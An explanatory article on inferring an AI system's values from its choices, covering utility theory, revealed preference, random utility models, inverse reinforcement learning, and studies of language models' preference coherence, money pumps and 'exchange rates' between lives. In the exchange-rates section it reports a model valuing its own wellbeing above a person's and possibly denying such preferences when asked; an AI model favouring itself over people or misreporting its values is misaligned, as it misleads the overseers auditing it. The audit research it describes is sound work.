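# Inferring an AI's values from its choices when preferences are intransitive or non-consequentialist

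## How values are inferred from choices

Inferring an agent's values from its choices means finding a ranking of outcomes that would explain why it chose as it did. Economists have done this with shoppers for most of a century, and engineers have done it with expert drivers and pilots. Training shapes what an AI system pursues but produces no description of it that an auditor could read, so researchers now infer it from the system's choices.

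The *observed agent* is the person or AI system whose choices serve as evidence of its values. Most tools for studying it assume that it has a single stable ranking of outcomes and that its choices follow this ranking, with some error. Much of the disagreement over how to infer an AI's values is about what to do when that assumption fails.

### Preferences and utility functions

Suppose an AI assistant can spend its next hour debugging a program (A), translating a letter (B) or planning a trip (C). *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) treats preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For each pair of options, the agent reports which one it prefers or that it finds them equally good. The answers form a *preference relation* if they are complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that the agent gives an answer for every pair. *Transitivity* means that if the agent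 finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If there are finitely many outcomes and preferences are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. To prove this, suppose we start at any outcome and keep moving to a worse one. Transitivity means we can never return to an outcome we have left, so we must eventually reach one with nothing below it. We assign 1 to that outcome and any tied with it, then set them aside. We assign 2 to the lowest-ranked group among the remaining outcomes, and continue until none remain. Outcomes removed later are always better than those removed earlier, so the numbers match the ranking.

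If the assistant picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, it has a *preference cycle*, and its preferences are *intransitive*. Every option has another below it, so the walk down from one option to the next may never stop. No numbers can represent these preferences either, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Numbers of this kind show only the order of preferences, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. To measure *how much* better one outcome is than another, theorists use preferences between gambles. The classic result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which adds two conditions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of it. Under *continuity*, if an agent ranks three gambles from best to worst, it prefers some mixture of the best and the worst to the middle one, and prefers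 the middle one to some other mixture. Under *independence*, mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. An agent that meets all the conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are then meaningful. For example, if the assistant is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, the utility of B is exactly halfway between those of A and C.

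### Revealed preference

A questionnaire records what an agent reports. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead, without mentioning mental states. Most economists have not accepted so strict a definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, but they still use the tests developed from his proposal.

An agent that buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another is said to reveal a preference for the bundle it bought. These revealed preferences link into chains. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out the standard test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under GARP, if a chain leads from bundle X down to bundle Y, the agent must never have bought Y when X cost strictly less.

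Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and she buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she buys four apples and two loaves. Tuesday's basket would have cost $8 on Monday, so her Monday choice reveals that she prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost $8 on Tuesday, so her Tuesday choice reveals that she prefers Tuesday's. This contradiction violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The Critical Cost Efficiency Index, a common measure of how badly an agent violates GARP, is the fraction to which an analyst must shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. Her score is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent shopper's is 1.

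In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing, concave utility function would have produced it. Purchases that fail GARP therefore rule out every utility function of that kind. If they pass, Andrews points out, no further test of the same data could show that the agent isn't a utility maximiser. But many utility functions will fit the data, so passing doesn't show which one the agent has, and that one could be terrible.

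### Random utility models

GARP makes no allowance for randomness in choices. But people sometimes answer the same question differently when they face it twice, and language models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution. A *random utility model* accounts for this by adding random variation to each option's utility, so that the chooser picks the option with the highest total. Random utility models differ in the probability distribution used for that variation.

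The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a score s and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equivalently, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(s_A − s_B), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Say the assistant picks debugging over translating in 70% of trials (odds of 7 to 3) and translating over trip planning in 60% (odds of 3 to 2). The model then predicts odds of 7/3 × 3/2 = 7/2 for debugging over trip planning, or 78%, even if that pair was never tested. A measured rate of 55% over many trials would be strong evidence against the model.

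The *Thurstone model* draws each option's utility from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². If the draws are independent,

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose that for another assistant translating has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, while trip planning has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. The square root comes to √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so this assistant should pick translating with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Double both standard deviations and the same gap between the means yields only Φ(0.5), or 69%. The Thurstone model can thus describe an agent that is steady about some options and erratic about others. The Bradley–Terry model has one score per option and no room for that.

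Once choices are probabilities, transitivity needs restating. A convention from the economists Block and Marschak counts A as at least as good as B when the agent chooses A at least half the time. *CurmElo*, a paper on rankings built from *forced choices* (questions that make the agent pick one of the listed options), starts from the same convention. Two versions of transitivity matter most:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if the agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time.
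- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same conditions, it picks A over C at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities.

If debugging has a mean of 1.2 and a large standard deviation of 2.4 for the second assistant, the Thurstone formula predicts that it will choose debugging over translating 53% of the time, translating over trip planning 84%, and debugging over trip planning 68%. The weak version holds because 68% is above half, but the strong version fails because 68% is below 84%. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three numbers, because scores that fit the first two must predict 86% for debugging over trip planning. If the assistant chose debugging over trip planning only 40% of the time, the weak version would fail too, and its majority choices would form a cycle.

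The difference between weak and strong stochastic transitivity matters for anyone trying to infer a ranking from choices. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, note that weak stochastic transitivity is exactly the condition under which some utility function agrees with all the majority choices, so no single ranking matches the majority choices of an agent that violates it. An agent that does have such a ranking can still violate the strong version if its choices are noisier for some options than for others. In people, the psychologist Jörg Rieskamp and his colleagues found plentiful evidence of violations of the strong version but only thin evidence of violations of the weak one. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* uses this conclusion as a target for its model of human choice.

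### Inverse reinforcement learning

The models above deal with one-off choices, but AI agents often act in sequences, where each step changes what they can do next. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes in an environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the framework behind IRL as a dynamic version of the random utility model.

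The analyst begins with a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that a given action leads to a given next state, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a reward function. The reward is normally *Markov*, which means that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on earlier history. The analyst then removes the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that text generation can be described as a Markov decision process with no reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text.

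The data are *trajectories*, records of the states the agent was in, the actions it took in them, and the states that followed. Trajectories don't include rewards, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) identifies this omission as the reason the problem is an inverse one.

To get from trajectories to rewards the analyst needs a claim about how rewards turn into behaviour. Assuming perfect behaviour would be too brittle, because a single slip could rule out the right reward. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann* or softmax assumption, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

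P(a in state s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ_b e^Q(s,b)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s: its immediate reward plus the discounted value the agent can expect afterwards. The sum runs over all actions b available in s. A driver choosing among three roads with values 2, 1 and 0 takes them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each extra unit of value multiplies a road's probability relative to the others by e, roughly 2.7. With only two actions, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with the Q values as scores.

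The analyst then fits a reward function to the observed actions by proposing one, working out the Q values it implies, computing how probable the actions would then have been, and adjusting the reward to make them more probable. Each round requires solving the whole decision problem again, so IRL takes a lot of computation in large environments. At the junction, the driver takes the best road about 2.7 times as often as the next best, so the two roads' values differ by about 1. If the best road has value 2 and leads to a place worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for taking it is 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Frequencies at one junction determine only the differences between values, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Even then, many reward functions may fit the same behaviour.

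Kang proves that the Boltzmann formula can be derived from two different accounts of how an agent chooses. In the first, the agent always takes the best action, but private shocks from a roughly bell-shaped (Gumbel) distribution shift the value of each action just before it chooses. In the second, the agent deliberately randomises because it gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. When the shocks and the bonus have matching scales, the two accounts give identical probabilities, so no number of trajectories can distinguish them. A good fit to the formula is therefore no evidence that the variation in an agent's choices is error.

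Rawat and Rust argue for inferring a reward, rather than just training a system to copy behaviour, because a reward supports predictions about circumstances that nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little evidence from its history of what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict how the market would behave under other rates. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. An auditor would likewise use an AI's inferred values to predict what it will do in situations where no one has observed it.

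### From people to language models

The first tests of AI systems were the simplest. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to allocate in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997, higher than human subjects', although the scores shifted with the wording of the tasks. Andrews observes that the tasks offered only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer tasks would give a model more chances to fail. It is also unclear what the terms of revealed preference theory refer to in such tests. The theory was made for one agent facing explicit budgets, but in many tests of language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the prompt stands in for the budget and the generated text for the bundle.

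Choice probabilities are easier to measure in language models than in people. A psychologist has to estimate them from repeated trials, and human subjects get tired. Song and colleagues, who tested 20 language models for preference cycles, read the probabilities directly from each model's output for the first token of its answer.

IRL has long been used in robotics but, according to *IR³* (2026), has so far seen little use in auditing language models that are already trained. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested it on a model they had trained to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward in advance. They paired this model's replies with the original model's replies to the same prompts, treated each pair as a Bradley–Terry choice in favour of the less toxic model's reply, and inferred a reward from these choices. Because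 several rewards could explain the same text, they estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. When they retrained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it had under the true one. This result is encouraging, but in this case a single reward function really had shaped the behaviour.

### Choices that resist the tools

Cycles are the most direct problem, and they can arise without any randomness. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an agent that compares options on three criteria and picks whichever wins on two of them. Suppose the assistant ranks its jobs A, B, C by speed, B, C, A by usefulness, and C, A, B by cost. It then picks A over B on speed and cost, B over C on speed and usefulness, and C over A on usefulness and cost, so its choices cycle even though each criterion is transitive. Of about 1,300 people who compared nine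 holiday packages in pairs on Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire, only 15% gave fully transitive answers. The traditional worry about cycles is the *money pump*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays a dealer ten cents for each swap, ends up with the stamp she started with, and pays again. The argument requires the further assumption that she keeps paying no matter what she has already lost.

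*Context-dependence* is a change in the choice between two options caused by the other options on offer or by the framing. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this does not happen. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* gives the example that, under the model, a person's preference for clementines over grapefruit must be the same whether the other foods in the study are all citrus or include cheesecake. Framing can also make choices intransitive. In the holiday questionnaire, a quarter of respondents were intransitive over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Almost all of them called those two equally good when shown them together, but judged them differently against the third.

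*Non-consequentialist choice* is harder to spot because it can look consistent. It is guided by something other than the value of outcomes, such as a duty, a right or a promise. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant has to book a follow-up appointment. The patient's private record shows which kind of appointment she needs, and the assistant could open it and finish the task in seconds, but she has not given permission. The assistant asks the nurse instead, waits an hour for the reply, and makes the same booking it would have made from the record.

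In the log, the assistant chose a slow route over a fast one. A random utility model can explain this by giving the slow route a higher score, and IRL can explain it with a negative reward for opening the record. The assistant may indeed have weighed privacy against time. But it may instead have followed a *constraint*, a rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would lead to a better outcome. An assistant that weighs privacy against time would open the record if the stakes were high enough, for example if the delay were a week or the patient were in danger, while one under a strict constraint never would. The log covers only one quiet afternoon at the clinic, so it fits both explanations.

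## The view that an AI has one utility function and random error

The simplest account of an AI system's inconsistent choices is that the system has one ranking of outcomes but sometimes chooses against it, as a person who prefers tea to coffee sometimes orders coffee. On this view, an analyst who averages over enough choices can recover the ranking and discard the rest as error.

Language models usually draw their answers at random, which is an obvious source of such error. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that must state its choice in a single token exactly follows a conditional logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The network computes a number (a *logit*) for each possible token, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the answers. On any one menu, the logits for "A" and "B" can therefore serve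 as utilities, with the random draw as the error.

A language model computes new logits for every prompt, so they need not reflect a single utility function. The same outcome could get a high logit when paired with one alternative and a low logit when paired with another, or a higher logit when labeled option A than when labeled option B. Whether a single set of scores fits the model's choices across all menus is an empirical question. If it does, scores fitted to some of the choices should predict the rest. And if the inconsistencies are mistakes, more capable models should make fewer of them.

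### Fitting utilities to 23 models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They generally put each prompt to a model ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

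There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They fitted a Thurstone model to a random selection of pairs, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had similar mean utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the model each time. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger AI models.

The chance of a cycle in a randomly sampled triple of outcomes also fell, to below 1% for the largest models. An agent that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so arbitrary answers can't explain the result. But cycles are more likely among options that are hard to compare, and the outcomes differ so much that many triples contain no close call. Even a rate of 1% would leave about 200,000 cycles among the 20.7 million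 possible triples.

In the next test, the researchers fitted a utility to a gamble, such as a coin flip between $100 and nothing, as they would for any other outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, including when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates. Differences between utilities are meaningful only if the agent values a gamble at roughly the average utility of its prizes.

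Larger models also seemed to value some states as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states, the models' utilities for the starting states matched the chances of reaching a good end state more closely as model size increased. The match broke down when the researchers made the chances unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

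Mazeika and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted an outcome's mean utility and variance from the activity that arose when a model read that outcome alone. In the largest models, the probes accounted for choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence that choices alone couldn't provide, and it suggests that the model represents something like an outcome's value before it is given an alternative. But a probe picks up whatever correlates with the choices, so its success doesn't show that the network uses this information when it chooses.

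The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, across typos, altered punctuation and different option labels, and between questions asked alone and questions placed after long software-engineering logs. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in free-form answers, for instance when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire. That question is still hypothetical, and a 2026 replication found a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour.

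One departure from the textbook model is too regular to be random error, and collecting more answers would only confirm it. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the sum at which each model would be indifferent. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, in which value falls steeply at first and then levels off, and larger models fitted such curves better than smaller ones. People often discount this way too, and it makes them reverse their choices. Suppose a payment t months away is worth its face value divided by 1 + t. Then $150 in a month is worth only $75, which is less than $100 today. If both payments are a year further off, the $100 is worth about $7.70 and the $150 about $10.70. An agent that applies this curve afresh each month will therefore plan a year ahead to wait for the $150, but take the $100 when it becomes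 available.

If a model has one utility function, developers might be able to edit it. Mazeika and colleagues used another language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Order effects and indifference

In close comparisons, even the best models often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whichever outcome was listed there, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the format gives the models no other way to express. Averaging a model's choices over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and across many models this predicted held-out choices much better.

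The better predictions show that a position-driven answer carries little information about the outcomes, but not that the model finds the outcomes equally good. A model that always picks the first option, one that flips a coin, and one that can't compare the outcomes at all would each be recorded as 50–50. An analyst could instead treat position as a feature with its own utility, which in these comparisons would outweigh the difference between the outcomes.

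### What a single score does to a cycle

Fitting scores can hide a cycle in much the same way. Suppose the assistant from the earlier examples picks debugging (A) over translating (B), translating over trip planning (C), and trip planning over debugging, each 80% of the time.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Debugging wins 0.8 of its comparisons with translating and 0.2 of those with trip planning, for a total of 1, and the other two options also total 1. Only equal scores predict this total for every option (0.5 + 0.5 = 1), so the model predicts 50% for every comparison.

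| Comparison | Cyclic assistant | Indifferent assistant | Bradley–Terry prediction for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| B over C | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| C over A | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The assistant has a strong preference within each of the three pairs of jobs, but the scores make it look indifferent. Anyone who had noticed the cycle could predict its choices correctly 80% of the time, compared with 60% using the best ranking, which must get one pair wrong.

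A Thurstone model is more flexible but can't represent the cycle either. It can match the 80% for A over B if C's utility has a very large variance, but then it predicts about 50% for both comparisons that involve C. It can never predict more than 50% for all three preferences in the cycle, because the option with the higher mean utility is always chosen more often.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model of any form can reproduce a cycle, so the problem isn't limited to these formulas. The paper also notes that majority votes among three people with different rankings can cycle, even though none of them has made a mistake. The assistant's choices cycled in the same way when it compared jobs on three criteria.

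A good overall fit is weak evidence that no small subset of outcomes contains cycles. If a few dozen outcomes out of 500 formed strong cycles, the average accuracy would hardly change. To find such cycles, an analyst has to compare predicted and observed choice frequencies pair by pair.

### A revealed-preference test on moral questions

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used GARP, the economists' test, and got much less tidy results. He asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for the good of society. The models answered each on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

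Seror gave the answers prices so that the models' choices could be tested against GARP. After one round without constraints, each model faced 160 rounds in which it picked one of 100 sets of five answers, and every set cost exactly 12 points. In each round, a step of agreement cost 2 points on one question and 1 point on the others. Seror also reversed the scales of different questions in different rounds, so that a step of disagreement cost points instead.

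Suppose each point of agreement with the first question counts double against a model's budget, and the model picks the answers 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, which use 8 + 4 = 12 units. The answers 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 would have used only 9, so the choice reveals a preference for the first set. In another round, agreement with the second question counts double, and the model picks 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, which uses 12 units, when the first set would have used 9. The two choices contradict each other, so they violate GARP. The contradiction disappears once the analyst shrinks the budgets to 9/12 of their size, so the efficiency index for these two choices is 0.75.

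The models' scores ran from 0.17 to 0.42, so none came close to satisfying GARP. The scores were low partly because each menu listed only 100 of the sets that met the price constraint, so even a model with perfectly stable preferences might not have found the set it liked best. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers scored as high as it did.

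Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level, and two (versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet) also passed at the 1% level. If all 39 had been choosing at random, about two would have passed at 5%. So some of the models probably have fairly stable moral preferences, but the evidence for the whole group is weak. GPT-4o, whose choices Mazeika and colleagues found highly coherent, did not pass. It scored 0.33, and 30% of the random choosers did at least as well.

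The two results may be compatible, since a defender of the one-utility view can say that harder questions produce more error. Choosing among 100 rows of five numbers is much harder than choosing between a kayak and a horse, and several models answered "Option 1" in every constrained round. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 almost perfectly consistent when the task involved only two goods.

The lowest scores are harder to explain as one utility function plus random error. For five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, more than 96% of the random choosers scored at least as high. Chance would account for only one or two such models. Random error should pull a model's score down towards that of the random choosers but not below it. Unless the low scores were due to chance, these models were contradicting themselves systematically.

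Seror estimated utility functions for the seven models that passed, but he warns that their validity is limited because none fully satisfied GARP. Most of the estimated ideal answers were near the middle of the scale. Llama 3.2 1B had answered 0 to all five questions in the unconstrained round, but its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Its fitted utility function and its direct answers therefore imply quite different values.

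### Why capable agents might lose their cycles

The case for a single utility function depends partly on a prediction about future systems. If preference cycles make an agent lose resources, then training, competition or the agent's own reflection should remove the cycles. The argument for this loss is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) defends at book length in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

A dealer could pump money out of the assistant just as one did with the stamp collector. Suppose the assistant has a budget, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds C. It gives the dealer C and $1 for B, then B and $1 for A, and finally A and $1 for C. It now holds C again and has lost $3.

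This works only if the assistant prefers A to having both B and the dollar. The dealer can lower the price, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that a small enough payment may not exist. Charging $1 with a tiny probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because the dealer needs a physical way to produce that probability.

An assistant that looks ahead can also avoid losing money. Suppose it holds A and knows it will be offered the chance to trade A for C, then C for B, then B and $1 for A. Working backwards, it sees that if it held B at the end, it would pay the dollar for A, so accepting B in the second trade would leave it with A and a dollar less. It prefers C to that, so it would refuse the second trade. It therefore accepts the first trade, keeps C, and pays nothing.

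Gustafsson accepts that an agent with foresight can avoid the standard money pump, but argues that other pumps work on such agents. In one of these, the dealer first offers the assistant A for $1. If it declines, he offers B for free, and if it declines again, it can choose between C and A for free. At the last step it would choose C. Declining B would therefore get it C, and it prefers B, so it would take B at the second step. Declining the first offer would therefore get it B, and it prefers A to B even at a cost of $1, so it pays. Yet it could have had A for free by declining twice and then choosing A. The assistant could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, but Gustafsson argues that this solution has problems when worked out in detail.

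Andrews reports that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed in 2025 that language models have intransitive preferences that make it possible to build money pumps against them. They also built *Dutch books*, combinations of bets that exploit incoherent probabilities and guarantee a loss. Economists measure how much an adversary could extract with an index that is positive exactly when purchases violate GARP. The shopper with the apples and loaves spends $20 over two days. A trader could buy each day's basket on the other day for $8 and sell it to her for $10, earning $4 in total, or 20% of her spending.

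Developers could try to remove such weaknesses by penalising violations of GARP during training, as Andrews proposes. This requires no human labels. Models might also want to remove their own cycles. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers collect a model's choices between pairs of resources, find any cycles, and ask the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove them.

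It is less clear how strong these pressures are in practice. A chatbot that owns nothing and starts each conversation afresh has little to lose to a dealer. Training also doesn't always make choices more consistent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models and found that most choices were transitive, and that the only violations came from versions trained to chat and follow instructions. Later tests of coherence have had mixed results, and Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that answers to questions about preferences became more human-like, not more rational, as models got larger.

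An agent whose preferences are no longer cyclic may still lack a complete ranking of its options. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness as an axiom. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem isn't about exploitation, so any claim that agents who violate its axioms will lose money needs a separate argument.

The money-pump argument for completeness is disputed. Suppose the assistant prefers debugging for free to debugging at a cost of $1, but has no preference between translating and either of them. This is a gap in the ranking rather than a tie, since a dollar would break a tie. No utility function can represent the gap, because translating would need the same number as two options that have different numbers. A dealer might lead the assistant from free debugging to translating and then to debugging at a cost of $1. But the assistant can avoid paying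 for nothing, and keep the gap, if it never takes an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Gustafsson thinks money pumps support completeness as well. The dispute depends largely on whether a rational agent may let options it no longer has affect what it chooses now.

Forced choices can't settle which kind of agent a model is, because a model with a gap must still answer "A" or "B".

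### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* put prices on people. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to outcomes in which different numbers of people from various countries were saved from terminal illness. For each country X they then fitted a curve for the utility of N lives:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

An exchange rate is the pair of numbers at which two curves give the same utility. If two countries both have a = 1 and their b values differ by 2.3, ten lives from one are worth one life from the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. On this measure, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ten Christian lives for one atheist's. In a similar comparison, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

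Olli Järviniemi objected to the phrase "willing to trade". A reader would take it to mean that GPT-4o, advising on a military conflict, would sacrifice nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person. The reader might also expect the model to count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to accept ten times the risk of death for American employees if it ran a company. Researchers could test each of these predictions in a simulation. Instead, they had recorded one-letter answers, fitted a Thurstone model, fitted logarithmic curves to its output, and solved for the point where two curves meet. Järviniemi thought this gave very little evidence for any of the three predictions. Another commenter pointed out that a person facing such a question might reject its premise, pick a letter because the format required one, and behave quite differently when lives were at stake.

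Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the questions were about saving people who would otherwise die, not about which people the model preferred. He also said the logarithmic curves fitted very well, and the team had left out the cases where they didn't, so the conversion lost little. He responded to the wider worry that answers to a questionnaire may not carry over to real decisions by saying that values about hypothetical situations matter in themselves. If someone says they hate people from a certain country, most of us would find that worrying even without proof that they would attack anyone.

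That is a fair defence of studying the answers, but it doesn't support conclusions about what GPT-4o would do. The size of the rates also needs careful interpretation, even where the curves fit perfectly. Suppose the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, so that a is only 0.2 for both countries. A gap of 0.46 between the b values then gives a rate of ten to one, since 0.46 / 0.2 = 2.3 and e^2.3 is about 10. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the same gap means the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time. The ten-to-one rate sounds far more alarming than the 68% figure, although both describe the same choices.

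A third critic reran the released code with a fuller description of each option. Where an original option stated only that 600 Christians are saved, the new version added that 500 Muslims die, and the alternative was the reverse. The gaps between religions and between countries became much smaller in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The critic suggested that the models may have treated the original options as news. If a disease is rare in America, news that an American has been saved from it also reveals that an American caught it. That can be worse news than the same rescue elsewhere, even to someone who values both lives equally.

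Mazeika answered that the fuller wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. He also said the news effect shouldn't arise, because terminal illness is common everywhere. But he agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function. He said the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one when the models could reason before answering, and he compared the two sets of values to fast and slow thinking in people. A shift that large and regular isn't random error. Either the quick answers distort what the model values, or the model values different things when it reasons first.

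## The view that values must be separated from flawed decision-making

GPT-4o may value lives about equally, and its exchange rates may have shifted because answering with a single letter systematically distorts its choices. On this view, an agent has stable values and a *planner*, the possibly flawed decision procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. To infer the values from the behaviour, one must also work out the planner.

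A random utility model already contains a planner, but one that errs only at random, so its errors average out over many choices. Systematic errors don't average out, such as those of the hyperbolic discounter that plans to wait for $150 and then takes the $100. An analyst who allows only for random errors has to conclude that the agent's values changed during the year. If the analyst also allows for systematic errors, they can conclude that the agent valued the larger sum all along and that its planner gives too much weight to immediate rewards.

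Researchers have built some known human flaws into IRL by hand, as Owain Evans and colleagues did with hyperbolic discounting (recounted in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). But the analyst has to know beforehand which regularities in behaviour are flaws, and that is often unclear.

### A fixed rule that produces a cycle

Suppose the assistant scores its three jobs for usefulness and speed:

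| Job | Usefulness | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A (debugging) | 3 | 1 |
| B (translating) | 2 | 2 |
| C (trip planning) | 1 | 3 |

When two jobs differ in usefulness by more than 1 point, the assistant picks the more useful one. Otherwise it picks the faster one. Debugging and translating are only 1 point apart in usefulness, so it picks translating, which is faster. For the same reason it picks trip planning over translating. But debugging is 2 points more useful than trip planning, so it picks debugging over trip planning. These choices form the same cycle every time, so more data on these three pairs won't remove it.

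Is the threshold of 1 point a flaw, or part of what the assistant values? Here are some of the possible readings:

| What the assistant might value | What its planner would be doing | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Missing small gaps in usefulness and falling back on speed | 2 of 3 |
| Speed | Losing sight of speed when the gap in usefulness is large | 1 of 3 |
| The sum of the two scores | Breaking ties, since every job totals 4 | None |
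| Usefulness if the gap is large, speed otherwise | Working correctly | None |

All of these explanations fit the current assistant, but they imply different choices for a more capable version with a better planner. If the assistant values usefulness, that version should choose debugging every time, and if it values speed, that version should choose trip planning. If the threshold is part of the assistant's values, the more capable version should keep choosing in a cycle.

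More varied tests would help a little. If trip planning became much faster, its speed score might rise to 9, giving it a total of 10 against 4 for debugging. The assistant would still pick debugging, because the gap in usefulness is still 2. So it can't be maximising the sum with a perfect planner, but it could be doing so with a planner that ignores speed whenever usefulness differs a lot. An analyst who is free to adjust the planner can make any of the readings fit any observation.

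### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The rescue always works, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the complete description of what an agent does in every situation its *policy*, written π. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so the analyst is looking for a pair with

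p(R) = π

Even an analyst with perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, which no real analyst would have, couldn't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. For every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

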